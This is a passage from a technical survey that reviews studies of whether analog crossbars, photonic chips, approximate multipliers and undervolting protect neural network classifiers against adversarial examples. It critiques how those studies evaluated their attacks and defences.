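In *On the Intrinsic Robustness of NVM Crossbars Against Adversarial Attacks*, Roy, Chakraborty and colleagues (2020) measured both the transferred gain $T$ and the effect under adaptation $D$ in simulation. NVM is non-volatile memory, which keeps its contents without power. They ran a circuit simulator on sample voltages and conductances, then trained a small neural network to predict the output current from them. They used this network in place of the crossbar when running an image classifier. It always returns the same current for the same inputs, so their results reflect a repeatable mismatch between the hardware and the attacker's copy, with no effect from randomness.

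They simulated three crossbars and rated each by its non-ideality factor, the average fraction by which the output current differs from the ideal one. The factor was 0.07 for a crossbar called 64×64_300k, 0.14 for 32×32_100k and 0.26 for 64×64_100k. Each name gives the number of rows and columns, then the resistance, in ohms, of a device in its most conductive state.

The table shows accuracy under attack on the least ideal crossbar, 64×64_100k. In the transferred attacks, the attacker assumed ordinary digital hardware. In the adapted PGD attacks, the attacker had a matching model of the crossbar and used surrogate gradients. In the black-box ensemble attack, the attacker queried the target, trained three substitute networks on its outputs and ran PGD on the substitutes.

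| Attack | Digital hardware | Crossbar, transferred attack | Crossbar, adapted attack | $T$ | $D$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon = 1/255$ | 19.64% | 54.98% | 28.84% | +35.34 | +9.20 |
| PGD, CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon = 2/255$ | 0.51% | 17.22% | 1.87% | +16.71 | +1.36 |
| PGD, CIFAR-100, $\varepsilon = 1/255$ | 5.78% | 28.47% | 9.73% | +22.69 | +3.95 |
| PGD, ImageNet, $\varepsilon = 1/255$ | 0.40% | 10.30% | 0.80% | +9.90 | +0.40 |
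| Ensemble, CIFAR-10, $\varepsilon = 4/255$ | 18.91% | 30.35% | 1.27% | +11.44 | −17.64 |

Under PGD, about three quarters of the gain at $\varepsilon = 1/255$ on CIFAR-10 came from the attacker's ignorance of the crossbar, as did more than nine tenths of the gain at 2/255. A change of 1/255 is only a single brightness level, while most of the software defences in the previous section were tested at 8/255. The crossbar also lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 images, from 92.44% to 88.34%.

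The remaining 9.20 points might be a real gain, but they might also reflect the attack's limits. The attack ran only 30 steps and used the derivatives of an ideal network, even though the crossbar's currents were off by 26% on average. Roy and colleagues didn't try differentiating the small neural network that predicts those currents, which could give an attacker who knew the crossbar this well a much better gradient.

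The negative value of $D$ for the ensemble attack means that the attack worked far better when the attacker queried the crossbar than when the same kind of attacker queried digital hardware. It doesn't mean that the crossbar made the network more vulnerable in the worst case, since white-box PGD had already cut the digital network's accuracy to 0.51% at half this limit, leaving almost no robustness to lose. The ensemble result shows that an attacker who can query the hardware and read its scores doesn't need the weights.

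Roy and colleagues also tested software defences against the same transferred attacks. Rounding the input image to four bits, which is easy to add to any system, gave 55.29% accuracy at $\varepsilon = 1/255$, slightly better than the crossbar's 54.98%. Stochastic activation pruning reached 64.26%, even though Athalye and colleagues had already broken it. High accuracy under a transferred attack therefore doesn't show that a defence is hard to break.

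The Square results are weaker evidence of robustness than they look, because the attacker ran Square on digital hardware and the altered images still had to transfer to the crossbar. At $\varepsilon = 4/255$, Square left the digital network with 9.29% accuracy but the crossbar with 71.18%. Roy and colleagues reasoned that, because Square uses no gradients, the crossbar must be offering robustness "by modifying the inference itself". But Square stops as soon as the digital network misclassifies an image, which probably leaves many images just over the decision boundary, where a small error in the hardware can move them back. PGD keeps altering the image after the first misclassification, which would explain why even the nearly ideal 64×64_300k crossbar gained 27 points under Square and lost 2 under PGD. A gradient-free attack can reveal gradient masking only if the attacker runs it on the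 hardware being tested. When Roy and colleagues did run Square on a simulated crossbar, they allowed only 30 queries per image, and at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ the accuracy was 66.60%, compared with 67.50% on digital hardware.

#### When the attacker has the wrong model

An attacker may have a model of some analog hardware, but not of the chip they want to attack. Roy and colleagues gave the attacker a model of the 64×64_100k crossbar and tested the resulting images on the other two crossbars. On 64×64_300k, the network's accuracy was 43.45% under this attack and 17.56% under a plain digital attack. (They give 0.60% for the digital attack in their text, but that is the ImageNet figure in their table.) They concluded that in this case a wrong crossbar model is worse for the attacker than none.

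On 32×32_100k, though, the wrong model helped the attacker, reducing accuracy to 31.78% from 46.12% under the digital attack. The non-ideality factors may explain this. The factor for 64×64_300k is 0.07, which is closer to ideal digital hardware at 0 than to the attacker's crossbar model at 0.26, while the factor for 32×32_100k is 0.14, which is slightly closer to the crossbar model. The attack seems to work best with whichever available model most resembles the target, and an attacker who is unsure can try both.

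### Training the network for the attack or for the hardware

The networks in these tests had no other defence, so their robust accuracy was close to zero to begin with. A designer who cared about adversarial examples would probably start with adversarial training. Tao, Roy and colleagues (2021), in *On Noise Stability and Robustness of Adversarially Trained Networks on NVM Crossbars*, simulated that combination. They trained networks at several limits and attacked them with 50 steps of PGD, always assuming that the attacker knew the weights but not the crossbar. These are their results for a ten-layer network on CIFAR-10, first on digital hardware and then on the 64×64_100k crossbar:

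| Training | No attack | PGD, $\varepsilon = 2/255$ | PGD, $\varepsilon = 8/255$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 89.85% → 86.51% | 1.02% → 6.53% | about 0% → about 0% |
| Adversarial, at 2/255 | 84.55% → 75.98% | 69.42% → 66.26% | 16.2% → 27.79% |
| Adversarial, at 6/255 | 75.22% → 69.27% | 67.25% → 62.88% | 37.69% → 42.2% |

The crossbar mostly helped when the attack was stronger than those used in training, and otherwise did harm. According to Tao and colleagues, the crossbar's errors lower accuracy on every kind of image, but the mismatch makes the attack less effective. If adversarial training already protects against an attack of a given size, the mismatch adds little protection, so the net effect is lower accuracy.

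The losses are more informative than the gains. $D$ cannot exceed $T$ when the adapted attacks include the old ones, so a negative $T$ is enough to show that the hardware reduces robustness. At $\varepsilon = 2/255$, the crossbar lowered the robust accuracy of the two adversarially trained networks by 3.16 and 4.37 points, and a better attacker could only increase those losses. The gain of 11.59 points at $\varepsilon = 8/255$ is a transferred gain and might not hold under an adapted attack, which the study did not try. Tao and colleagues suggest that designers could train at a lower limit, which preserves more ordinary accuracy, and rely on the crossbar for the rest of the robustness. This would be risky unless the gain survived an adapted attack.

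Adversarially trained networks also tolerate analog errors badly. Across four networks, the 64×64_100k crossbar lowered ordinary accuracy by 6.4 points on average after ordinary training and by 10.3 points after adversarial training. The worst loss was 20.12 points. To find the cause, Tao and colleagues measured several properties of the layers. For a layer with weight matrix $A$ and input $x$, one of these is the smallest value, over 1,000 images, of

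$$\frac{\|Ax\|}{\|A\|_F\,\|x\|},$$

where $\|A\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. Random noise entering the layer grows in proportion to $\|A\|_F$, so a low ratio means that the layer amplifies noise more than it amplifies the image. In the later layers, which have the most direct influence on the answer, the ratio was lower after adversarial training.

Tao and colleagues also replaced the crossbar with Gaussian noise, added to each layer of a digital network and matched to the mean and standard deviation of the crossbar's errors. The gain was at most 4.85 points, less than half of the crossbar's. They conclude that arbitrary noise cannot reproduce the crossbar's robustness. That may be right. The simulated crossbar distorts a given computation in the same way each time, and the attacker's digital copy lacks that distortion, so the two differ more than they would with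 random noise of the same size. But an attacker who can query the crossbar can learn the distortion because it repeats, which weakens the defence.

Hardware-aware training is meant to help a network tolerate the chip's errors. *Nonideality-aware training makes memristive networks more robust to adversarial attacks* (Joksas, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2025) tested whether it also helps against attacks. A memristor is a device whose conductance can be set with voltage pulses, and some memristors get stuck at one value. In the paper's simulations, 10% or 20% of the devices were stuck in the low-conductance state. Training switched off a different random set of devices at each step, so the network learned not to depend on any particular device.

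Networks trained this way were considerably more accurate under attack than networks trained without stuck devices, even when the designer had guessed the number of stuck devices wrongly. Assuming 20% when the true figure was 10% worked better than guessing correctly. These networks were also more accurate with no attack, so at least part of the benefit comes from recovering accuracy lost to the stuck devices. The stuck devices themselves gave no clear protection. They lowered accuracy on unaltered images, and under strong attacks all the networks not trained this way were about equally inaccurate.

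The attack in this study was also about as weak as a gradient attack can be. Joksas and colleagues used a single step of the fast gradient sign method against a network with one hidden layer of 32 units, which classified small greyscale pictures of clothing. Their attacker assumed that no devices were stuck. The researchers argue that this is realistic because each chip has different stuck devices, and finding them might take physical access. But an attacker could average gradients over many random sets of stuck devices, as the designer did in training, without knowing anything about the specific chip.

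### A test on a physical chip

In a February 2025 paper in *Nature Communications*, Lammie and colleagues ran tests on the IBM chip as well as in simulation. They trained a small residual network on CIFAR-10 and compared five platforms. Accuracy on unaltered images was 88.42% for the original floating-point network, 87.80% after hardware-aware training, 86.56% on a simulated digital accelerator with four-bit weights, 84.85% on a software model of the chip and 84.31% on the chip itself.

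They attacked each platform with PGD, Square and OnePixel, and repeated the tests on the noisy platforms ten times. They built the attacks on the platform being tested, except for the chip, where they used attacks built on the software model. All three attacks succeeded least often on the chip, and the software model's results agreed well with the chip's. The attacks succeeded more often on the digital accelerator and most often on the original network.

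The main comparison is therefore between a transferred attack on the chip and attacks built specifically for the other platforms. The attacker knew how much noise to expect but not the particular errors in the chip's weights. That is still much more than the attacker knew in Roy and colleagues' transferred attacks.

#### Attacking through the chip

For the hardware-in-the-loop attack, Lammie and colleagues had to recover those errors. They sent 2,000 random inputs $x_b$ through each crossbar, recorded the outputs $\tilde{y}_b$, and looked for the weights that best explained them:

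$$\hat{G} = \arg\min_{\hat{G}} \sum_{b} \|\hat{G}x_b - \tilde{y}_b\|_2.$$

A crossbar column has at most 256 unknown weights, so 2,000 measurements are enough to average out much of the noise. The estimated weights include the programming errors, which would otherwise make the attacker's copy differ from the chip.

At each step of the PGD attack, the researchers recorded the layer inputs and final scores on the chip, then used them with the estimated weights to compute surrogate gradients. The steps had to run one after another, so the attack was slow and the conductances could drift while it ran. The researchers could correct for the drift by estimating the weights again. They also ran the OnePixel attack through the chip. Both attacks used 1,000 test images, 100 from each class.

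These attacks succeeded more often on the chip than attacks built on the software model, so knowledge of the individual chip helped the attacker. They still succeeded less often than attacks on the digital accelerator. This is the best evidence in favour of analog hardware, because $D$ was measured on a physical device and was positive.

It is hard to tell how much of the measured robustness a stronger attack would remove. Lammie and colleagues varied the number of steps in each attack and the size of the allowed change, $\varepsilon$. They compared platforms along a diagonal of the resulting grid, so attacks with a small $\varepsilon$ also had few steps. The usual way to test robustness is to fix $\varepsilon$ and add steps until they stop helping. This matters more for a noisy chip than for a digital one because an attacker needs extra steps to average out the noise, and stopping too early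 can make the chip look more robust than it is.

Lammie and colleagues don't mention EOT or random restarts in the preprint or its supplement. They left the remaining attack settings at the defaults of the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox, a software library. Their weight estimates removed much of the fixed error, but each gradient still came from a single noisy run of the image. The obvious next experiment was to average ten runs per step, which would have taken ten times as much chip time. Averaging might have made little difference, since PGD already averages some noise by itself, but the effect is unknown without that experiment.

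The network had no adversarial training either. In a check on the floating-point version, PGD fooled it on about 85% of images in only two steps. A chip could make such a fragile network more robust without making it robust enough to resist most attacks. Lammie and colleagues published the success rates on the chip as curves, so the gain is hard to compare with Roy and colleagues' figures or with the gain from adversarial training. Tao and colleagues' simulations also suggest that a chip that helps an undefended network may harm an adversarially trained one.

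### Which errors protect the network?

Lammie and colleagues tested each source of noise separately in the software model of the chip. They added noise to either the weights or the output, and either kept it fixed or changed it on every run. They scaled each kind to lower ordinary accuracy by the same amount, usually 5%, and then ran the PGD attack. Output noise gave more protection than weight noise, while fixed and changing noise protected about equally well.

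They conclude that it matters whether the size of the noise depends on the input, and that the location of the noise has negligible influence. But the experiment cannot separate these two properties, because the noise in the weights always depended on the input and the noise at the output never did. Separating them would require a test in which the output noise grows with the input.

Surprisingly, fixed output noise protected the network as well as noise that changed on every run. Fixed noise adds a constant to each output of a layer, much as a different set of biases would, so an attacker who knew the constants could compute exact gradients. The attack and the test may have used different draws of the noise, in which case the protection came from a mismatch between two simulated chips. Or both may have used the same draw, and the altered network was harder to fool because its decision boundary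 had shifted. Lammie and colleagues do not state explicitly whether the attack and the test shared one set of programmed weights. Repeating the experiment both ways would settle the question without requiring a chip.

Repeatable errors such as rounding contributed very little in Lammie and colleagues' simulations. This seems to contradict Roy and colleagues, whose crossbars had only repeatable errors and still gained 35 points. The results probably differ because the attackers knew different amounts about the hardware. Roy and colleagues measured their gain against attackers who assumed perfect hardware, whereas Lammie and colleagues built their simulated attacks on the same platform that they tested.

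More noise generally reduced both attack success and accuracy, and drift had a similar effect. Over a simulated week, the attacks tended to succeed less often as the network lost more than six points of ordinary accuracy. Lammie and colleagues expect the robustness to shrink as engineers make the devices more precise. They suggest that designers could keep some noise or add it deliberately, which would sacrifice some accuracy for robustness.

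### Is each attack good for only one chip?

Lammie and colleagues argue that few people could carry out adapted attacks. An attacker needs the voltages going into each layer, or a substitute such as a side-channel measurement, and must keep up with the drift. They also argue, as mentioned earlier, that the altered images work on only one chip.

The practical difficulty of an attack may be enough to protect some products. A camera that never reveals its class scores, for example, is much harder to attack than a chip on a laboratory bench. But the claim that attacks are specific to one chip needs to be tested separately, and Lammie and colleagues do not report trying images built on one chip against another. All copies of a product hold roughly the same weights, with different errors in each copy, so an attacker could build images that work against several copies at once by averaging gradients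 over them, or over simulated copies if only one chip is available.

Roy and colleagues' tables give mixed evidence on whether attacks transfer between crossbars. Their ensemble attack, built by querying the 64×64_100k crossbar, cut accuracy to 1.27% on that crossbar and to 1.45% and 1.95% on the two others. It transferred almost perfectly even though the crossbars had different designs, and so presumably differed more than two chips from the same production line. Their white-box PGD attack transferred much less well to 64×64_300k. The ensemble attack could change the input by up to 4/255, compared with 1/255 or 2/255 for PGD, and larger changes may survive a change of hardware better.

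### Larger networks and text

CIFAR-10 is a small problem, so Lammie and colleagues also used their chip model to simulate two larger ones. One was classifying 10,000 species of plants and animals. On unaltered images, the original network was 60.09% accurate and the simulated chip was 57.66% accurate. The platforms ranked in the same order as before, with the simulated chip the hardest to attack.

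The other was RoBERTa, a language model with about 125 million parameters, roughly 30 times more than the chip can hold. Its task was to decide whether the second of two sentences follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. Accuracy fell from 86.20% to 81.96% on the simulated chip. The attack used gradients to search for replacement words, with a penalty for changing the meaning. Over a range of settings, it succeeded less often on the simulated chip than on the other platforms.

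It's hard to know what counts as a successful attack on text, because changing a few words can alter what a sentence means, whereas a slightly altered photograph of a cat still shows a cat. In one published example, the attack turned a question about visiting historic sights and museums into "Dodo want go see see sights and tour traditional, movie?" Before the change, the correct answer was that a second question, about museums and galleries, followed from the first. A model that changes its answer for the garbled version may well be right. The RoBERTa result extends the pattern to another kind of model, but it is weaker evidence than the image tests, and no one ran it on a chip.

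### Photonic hardware

Photonic processors do the same matrix products with light and have their own imperfections. In *Adversarial attacks on an optical neural network*, Jiao, Song and Xiang (2022) built an image classifier from a mesh of interferometers, which split and recombine beams of light, and designed an attack for it. The classifier misclassified altered images that looked very similar to the originals. Computing with light therefore does not by itself protect against an attacker who takes the hardware into account.

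A more recent photonic study, *The Unlikely Hero* (Lu, Yin and colleagues, 2025), tests a defence against attackers who flip bits in the stored weights. The paper describes imperfections in photonic hardware as a built-in defender against adversarial attacks, but the defence does nothing about adversarial images. The defence stores the most sensitive weights in a code where no single bit matters much, and replaces weights that appear damaged with typical values from the same group. On CIFAR-10, it restored accuracy to between 83% and 86.7% while using about 2% more memory.

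## What have tests on error-prone and low-precision digital hardware shown?

Digital circuits that make errors stop many of the adversarial examples that attackers build for exact circuits. The evidence that they stop attackers who adapt is much weaker, and some error-prone circuits make a network easier to fool. Nearly all the evidence comes from simulation, because emulating arithmetic errors is slow and undervolted boards tend to crash.

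### Where the errors come from

An approximate multiplier gives wrong answers by design. Guesmi, Baklouti and colleagues (2020), in *Defensive Approximation*, designed one for 32-bit floating-point numbers, which consist of a sign, an exponent and a string of digits called the mantissa. They simplified only the part that multiplies the mantissas, which uses 81% of a multiplier's power. It is a grid of full adders, small circuits that add two bits $A$ and $B$ and a carry $C_{in}$ from another adder. An exact full adder outputs

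$$\text{Sum} = A \oplus B \oplus C_{in}, \qquad C_{out} = \text{the majority of } A, B \text{ and } C_{in},$$

where $\oplus$ gives 1 if its two inputs differ. The simplified one outputs

$$\text{Sum} = B, \qquad C_{out} = A.$$

The adder passes two of its three inputs through without adding them and ignores the third, so the sum bit is wrong for four of the eight possible inputs and the carry for two. The resulting products were off by about a third on average. In 100 million random multiplications, the product was too large in absolute value 96% of the time, and larger numbers generally gave larger errors.

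An undervolted circuit has the right logic but too little time. Islam, Alouani and Khasawneh (2021), in *Stochastic-HMDs*, give the usual approximation for the delay of a logic gate:

$$d \propto \frac{V_{DD}}{\beta\,(V_{DD}-V_t)^{\alpha}}.$$

$V_{DD}$ is the supply voltage, $V_t$ is the voltage at which a transistor switches on, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the gate and the manufacturing process. If $V_t$ is 0.4 V and $\alpha$ is 1.5, lowering the supply from 0.85 V to 0.65 V makes the gate about 85% slower. If the clock keeps its old speed, the slowest signals arrive late and the chip stores a wrong bit.

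The approximate multiplier's errors depend only on the numbers it multiplies, so every chip of the same design makes the same errors, and an attacker with one good emulator can reproduce them. Undervolting errors also depend on the individual chip, because $V_t$ varies slightly from transistor to transistor. *Using Undervolting as an on-Device Defense Against Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks* (Majumdar, Samavatian and colleagues, 2021) reports that the locations of the errors differ between chips but are consistent on any one chip.

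Islam and colleagues instead treat undervolting errors as random over time. They argue that an error depends on the operands, on what the circuit computed just before, and on the temperature. Dependence on the operands does not make the errors random for an attacker, because the same image produces the same operands every time, but dependence on temperature might. Running one image many times on one undervolted chip would show how much the output varies.

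### Defensive approximation

Guesmi and colleagues replaced the multipliers in the convolution layers of two trained networks with approximate ones, without retraining. Accuracy on unaltered images fell from 97.93% to 97.67% for LeNet-5, which classifies handwritten digits, and from 81% to 80% for AlexNet on CIFAR-10. They then used eight attacks to build adversarial examples on the exact networks and ran those examples on the approximate ones. Depending on the attack, between 1% and 28% still worked on LeNet-5 and between 12% and 38% on AlexNet. The paper's largest reported robustness gains, 99% and 87%, come from the attacks that transferred worst.

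These gains are against transferred attacks, and the way they were counted makes them look larger. Every example in the test had already fooled the exact network, so the attack success rate against that network was 100% by construction and the approximate network could not do worse. For example, an attack on 100 images might fool the exact network on 40. The approximate network might classify 10 of those 40 correctly but misclassify 15 of the other 60. By Guesmi and colleagues' measure, the attack success rate would fall from 100% to 75%, but robust accuracy would also fall, from 60% to 55%.

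The Carlini–Wagner attack and HopSkipJump, a decision-based attack, transferred worst to both networks. Both look for the smallest change that works, so a small error can undo it, as probably happened with Square on the simulated crossbars. This can't be the whole explanation, because DeepFool also looks for small changes and transferred better. *DNNShield* (2022), which presents another hardware defence, tested the idea more directly by varying how confidently the network had to misclassify the image in the Carlini–Wagner attack and a related attack called EAD. Most approximation defences did relatively well on low- and medium-confidence images, but those with a fixed error rate could not reliably detect high-confidence ones. An attacker can therefore get past such a defence without a model of its multiplier, by changing the image enough that the network misclassifies it with high confidence.

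Guesmi and colleagues also simulated an attacker who queries the approximate LeNet-5 for labels, trains a substitute on them and attacks the substitute. The resulting images fooled the approximate network 0% to 27% of the time. The same procedure fooled the exact network 100% of the time with all eight attacks. That rate is suspiciously high, because Tramèr and colleagues found that attacks on a substitute typically succeed less than half the time. Perhaps Guesmi and colleagues again kept only examples that fooled the exact network.

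#### Attacking the approximate network itself

The 2020 study includes a white-box test of the approximate network. Emulating the multiplier was so slow that generating one adversarial example took five to six days. The researchers therefore used only two attacks, Carlini–Wagner and DeepFool, on a limited number of digits. They measured how large a change each attack needed, but not robust accuracy within a fixed $\varepsilon$. On the approximate network, the average $L_2$ distance was 1.23 greater for Carlini–Wagner and 5.12 greater for DeepFool. They report that the mean squared change was six times larger for Carlini–Wagner and three times larger for DeepFool, though their signal-to-noise figures imply roughly the reverse.

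Larger changes might mean that the boundary is farther away, or only that the attacks searched badly. The approximate product jumps as its inputs vary, much as k-WTA's outputs did, so the gradients may have been misleading.

The follow-up, *Defending with Errors* (Guesmi, Alouani and colleagues, 2022), applied the same idea to BFloat16, a 16-bit format with a shorter mantissa. This made the emulation fast enough for white-box tests at a fixed $\varepsilon$. LeNet-5 kept 80% accuracy under the single-step fast gradient sign method and 85% under 40 steps of PGD, both at $\varepsilon = 0.5$. Under the same two attacks, AlexNet kept 80% and 90% on CIFAR-10 at $\varepsilon = 0.06$. VGG-11, a larger image classifier, kept 90% on ImageNet under PGD at the same $\varepsilon$.

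The LeNet-5 result cannot be real robustness. The pixels in these digit images run from 0 to 1, so an attacker who can change each one by 0.5 can turn every image into the same uniform grey. The network gives that grey image one label, which is right for only about a tenth of the digits, so a competent attack would leave at most about 10% accuracy. PGD also did less damage than a single gradient step, which is another sign that the robustness is not real.

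Guesmi and colleagues explain that the images that survived at every $\varepsilon$ were those whose gradient was almost zero, and that stacking approximate layers made the gradient vanish. This is gradient masking, although they do not use that term for their own defence and present the vanishing gradient as part of the protection.

One cause may be that the multiplier tends to make products too large. If two classes have scores that differ by 1, the network gives the higher one a probability of 73%. If the errors multiply both scores by five, that probability rises to 99.3% and the label stays the same. The loss is now nearly flat, so its gradient is tiny, but the boundary between the two classes has not moved. In the 2020 study, 74.5% of digits had a confidence margin above 0.8 on the approximate network, compared with fewer than 20% on the exact one. Guesmi and colleagues take this as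 a reason for the robustness, but it could equally be a reason why the attacks failed even if the network is no more robust.

They acknowledge that an adaptive attack is possible. The multiplier always makes the same errors for the same input, so an attacker could use a surrogate gradient. They suggest adding random errors as a countermeasure but do not try the attack. The attack would be slow on VGG-11, where one forward pass took two hours even with parallel computing, so 40 steps would take more than three days per image. On LeNet-5, a forward pass took nine seconds, so an attacker who used the exact network for the backward pass could run 40 steps in about six minutes and attack 100 digits in ten hours.

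The 2022 study also shows a limit on how much error a network tolerates. Approximating every layer lowered accuracy by 14% on AlexNet and 26% on VGG-11. Most of the loss came from the first convolution layer, so the researchers kept that layer exact when they attacked these two networks.

### Approximate multipliers that reduce robustness

Siddique and Hoque (2021), in *Is Approximation Universally Defensive Against Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks?*, tested Guesmi and colleagues' claim on other multipliers. They took 8-bit multipliers from a public library, discarded those that reduced ordinary accuracy too much, and used the rest in LeNet-5 and AlexNet. They generated adversarial examples by running ten attacks on the exact networks, and counted all the test images, including those the exact network still classified correctly under attack.

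The table gives LeNet-5's accuracy before and after some of the attacks. The approximate column shows results for either L40 or JV3, the two worst of eight multipliers. The last column is the transferred gain $T$, in percentage points.

| Attack | Limit | Exact multiplier | Approximate multiplier | $T$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, $L_\infty$ | 0.05 | 98% → 97% | JV3: 93% → 70% | −27 |
| Iterative gradient (BIM), $L_\infty$ | 0.2 | 98% → 54% | L40: 90% → 23% | −31 |
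| PGD, $L_2$ | 2 | 98% → 81% | JV3: 93% → 57% | −24 |
| Contrast reduction, $L_2$ | 1.5 | 98% → 98% | JV3: 93% → 45% | −53 |

The last row is the source of the paper's headline claim that an attack can lower an approximate network's accuracy by 53% and the exact network's by only 0.06%. (The text attributes the 53% to L40, but the figure is in JV3's column.) The 53 points are measured from the exact network's accuracy. The attack lowered JV3's accuracy by 48 points, and the other five came from JV3's lower accuracy on unaltered images. Contrast reduction is an odd choice for a headline about adversarial attacks, because it only fades the image. The result shows that a network using this multiplier often misclassifies faded digits, which a user might encounter without any attacker.

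The gradient attacks are better evidence. They did not account for the approximate multipliers, yet they did more damage to the approximate networks than to the exact one. Adding an adapted attack to the same test could only make these losses larger. But the worst multipliers are not typical. Under the iterative gradient attack at 0.2, two of the eight reached 56% accuracy, slightly above the exact multiplier's 54%, and the other six did worse. On AlexNet, the approximate and exact networks performed so similarly under gradient attacks that Siddique and Hoque left the results out.

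Part of the disagreement with Guesmi and colleagues probably comes from the multipliers, since an 8-bit integer design with an average error of around 1.5% is very different from a floating-point one that is off by a third. How the studies counted misclassified images must matter too, because Siddique and Hoque could detect images that only the approximate network misclassified, which Guesmi and colleagues could not do with their transfer test.

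Results for a third group of multipliers are just as mixed. *Exploring DNN Robustness Against Adversarial Attacks Using Approximate Multipliers* (Askarizadeh, Farahmand and colleagues, 2024) tested six versions of two designs, DRUM and scaleTRIM. The paper summarises its results as a gain of up to 10% in robust accuracy with a loss of up to 7% in ordinary accuracy, but its detailed results also include a 30% drop in robust accuracy on a ResNet-50 network whose multipliers used only three of the eight bits.

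Many of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The gains on LeNet-5 were 1.5625%, which is exactly one image in 64, and the reported losses are also whole numbers of images out of 64. One of the attacks always moved pixels in steps of 0.2, even when the limit was as small as 0.005, so it could do little more than jump between the extremes of the allowed range. The experiments still took 14 days on a laptop.

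### Undervolting as a detector

Majumdar and colleagues propose two ways to use undervolting. In the first, the chip runs below its safe voltage so that the resulting errors might restore the correct label. This corrected 50% to 55% of adversarial inputs on average and used about 30% less energy. In the second, the device classifies each image once at normal voltage and once undervolted, and flags the image as adversarial if the labels differ. This detected 90% of adversarial inputs for VGG16 on ImageNet and 77% for DenseNet on CIFAR-10, but used about 70% more energy than a single run at normal voltage.

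The tests used 100 adversarial images per attack and 1,000 unaltered images per dataset. In one set of ImageNet results, the detector caught every image from the four attacks that aimed for the least likely class. It caught only 70% of the images from the fast gradient sign method, and correction restored the right label for only 10% of those. With the same settings, the detector passed about 90% of unaltered images. If one input in 1,000 were adversarial, a detector with a 90% detection rate and a 10% false alarm rate would raise roughly 100 false alarms for every adversarial image it caught.

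Some of the detection may come from retraining the network rather than from low voltage. Before deployment, the researchers retrained the network on a small set of images while it was making errors, so that it learned to tolerate them. The undervolted run used this retrained network, while the normal run used the original. Two networks with different weights will disagree about some adversarial images at any voltage. One retraining method, based on distillation, raised average detection on ImageNet from 76.2% to 90.1%. All three designs they compare include undervolting, so the comparison doesn't show how well the retrained network would do without it.

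#### What ran on hardware

Majumdar and colleagues planned to undervolt a real board, a Xilinx chip with programmable logic and a small processor. Errors appeared between about 0.660 V and 0.648 V, but the program that controlled the network kept crashing in that range, which they attribute to the processor sharing its power supply with the logic. They instead flipped bits at random in the board's multiplication circuits, and used a software simulation for the retraining and further tests. The simulation agreed closely with the board when they compared the two, but the board's errors in that check were also injected. The check therefore shows that the two ways of injecting errors match, but provides little evidence about whether real undervolting would produce errors of the same kind or in the same places.

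Even without crashes, it may be hard to hold a chip at the right error rate. Islam and colleagues lowered the voltage of an Intel processor, using a control that other researchers have used to attack such chips, and counted multiplications until one went wrong. This took a billion multiplications at 107 millivolts below the normal voltage but only 100,000 at 115 millivolts below, so a further drop of eight millivolts raised the error rate 10,000-fold.

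#### Attackers who know about the undervolting

The undervolting study includes two defence-aware attacks, both based on the Carlini–Wagner $L_2$ attack on ImageNet. One attacker knows that the device makes errors but not where, and adds random errors to the model while building the adversarial images. The other has full control of a similar device and builds the images on it. The study tested both sets of images on a different simulated device with its own pattern of errors. At an error rate of 0.2%, the detector caught 88% of the first attacker's images and 81% of the second's. At 2%, it caught all of them but also rejected about a fifth of ordinary images.

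This is decent evidence that someone who buys one copy of a product can't simply take adversarial images made with it and reuse them on another copy. It does not show what happens when an attacker can query the device they want to fool. This gap matters a great deal because Majumdar and colleagues rely on each chip's errors staying in the same places, which means an attacker can learn them.

An attacker without the target could also do better than either of these. To get past the detector, an image must receive the same wrong label in both runs. The Carlini–Wagner objective can include this directly:

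$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\left(f_0(x+\delta) + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f_{r_i}(x+\delta)\right).$$

Here $f_0$ measures how far the error-free network is from giving the attacker's chosen label, and $f_{r_i}$ does the same for a network with simulated error pattern $r_i$. Averaging over many patterns applies EOT across chips. The attacker can also demand high confidence, which defeated fixed-rate approximation in *DNNShield*. Majumdar and colleagues' random-error attack partly resembles this one, but they do not describe averaging gradients or raising the confidence.

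### An undervolted malware detector

Islam and colleagues applied undervolting to a small neural network that detects malware from the kinds of instructions a program executes. They trained and tested it on 3,000 malicious and 600 harmless programs, and it was 92.7% accurate. An attacker can query such a detector, train a copy on its outputs, and add harmless instructions to the malware until the copy classifies it as harmless. Without undervolting, adding one instruction to each basic block (a stretch of code without branches) lowered the detection rate from about 92% to about 24%.

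They then simulated undervolting by making a tenth of the arithmetic operations go wrong. Accuracy fell by only about two points, but the detector became harder to copy. The attacker's copy agreed with the undervolted detector on 75.5% of programs, down from 99.1% with the original. With the defender's own training data, the attacker reached 86.0%. Some of the drop in agreement is unavoidable, because a detector that errs at random will not always agree even with itself. An attacker could reduce the effect by submitting each program several times and taking the most common answer.

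When Islam and colleagues raised the undervolted detector's fault rate, it became harder to copy accurately, but programs built to evade the copy also evaded the detector more often. They attribute the increase in evasion to the detector's falling accuracy. The paper also gives a formal argument that randomness makes a detector harder to copy, but this does not guarantee protection against evasion.

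The simulated fault rates are also far above what the real processor reached. A simulated rate of one wrong operation in ten is 10,000 times the rate of one in 100,000 recorded on the processor at the lowest voltage in the fault count. Larger voltage reductions crashed the whole system.

Randomness may suit a malware detector better than an image classifier, though. An attacker only has to fool a classifier once, but malware has to evade the detector at every check. If a program has an 80% chance of evading each check, and the checks are independent, it has only an 11% chance of evading ten in a row. Repeated checks also make it more likely that a harmless program will be flagged at least once.

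### Low precision as a control

Ordinary chips already use low-precision arithmetic to save energy, so it is a good control for the more unusual designs. If rounding the same network gives as much robustness, the errors of an approximate or undervolted chip have added none. In the previous section, rounding the input image to four bits matched a simulated crossbar. Majumdar and colleagues also compared undervolting with feature squeezing, a software method that simplifies the image and checks whether the label changes. With about 93% of ordinary images accepted, feature squeezing with a simple smoothing filter detected 85.4% of adversarial images on CIFAR-10, and undervolting detected 81.25%. On ImageNet, undervolting detected 85.2% and feature squeezing 79.4%.

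Quantisation, the usual way to lower precision, replaces each number $x$ with an integer

$$q = \text{round}(x/s) + z,$$

where $s$ is the step size and $z$ is the integer that represents zero. With 8 bits there are 256 possible values, and with 16 bits there are 65,536, so an 8-bit step is about 257 times coarser over the same range. Rounding removes many small differences, but a number near the edge of a step can jump to the next one.

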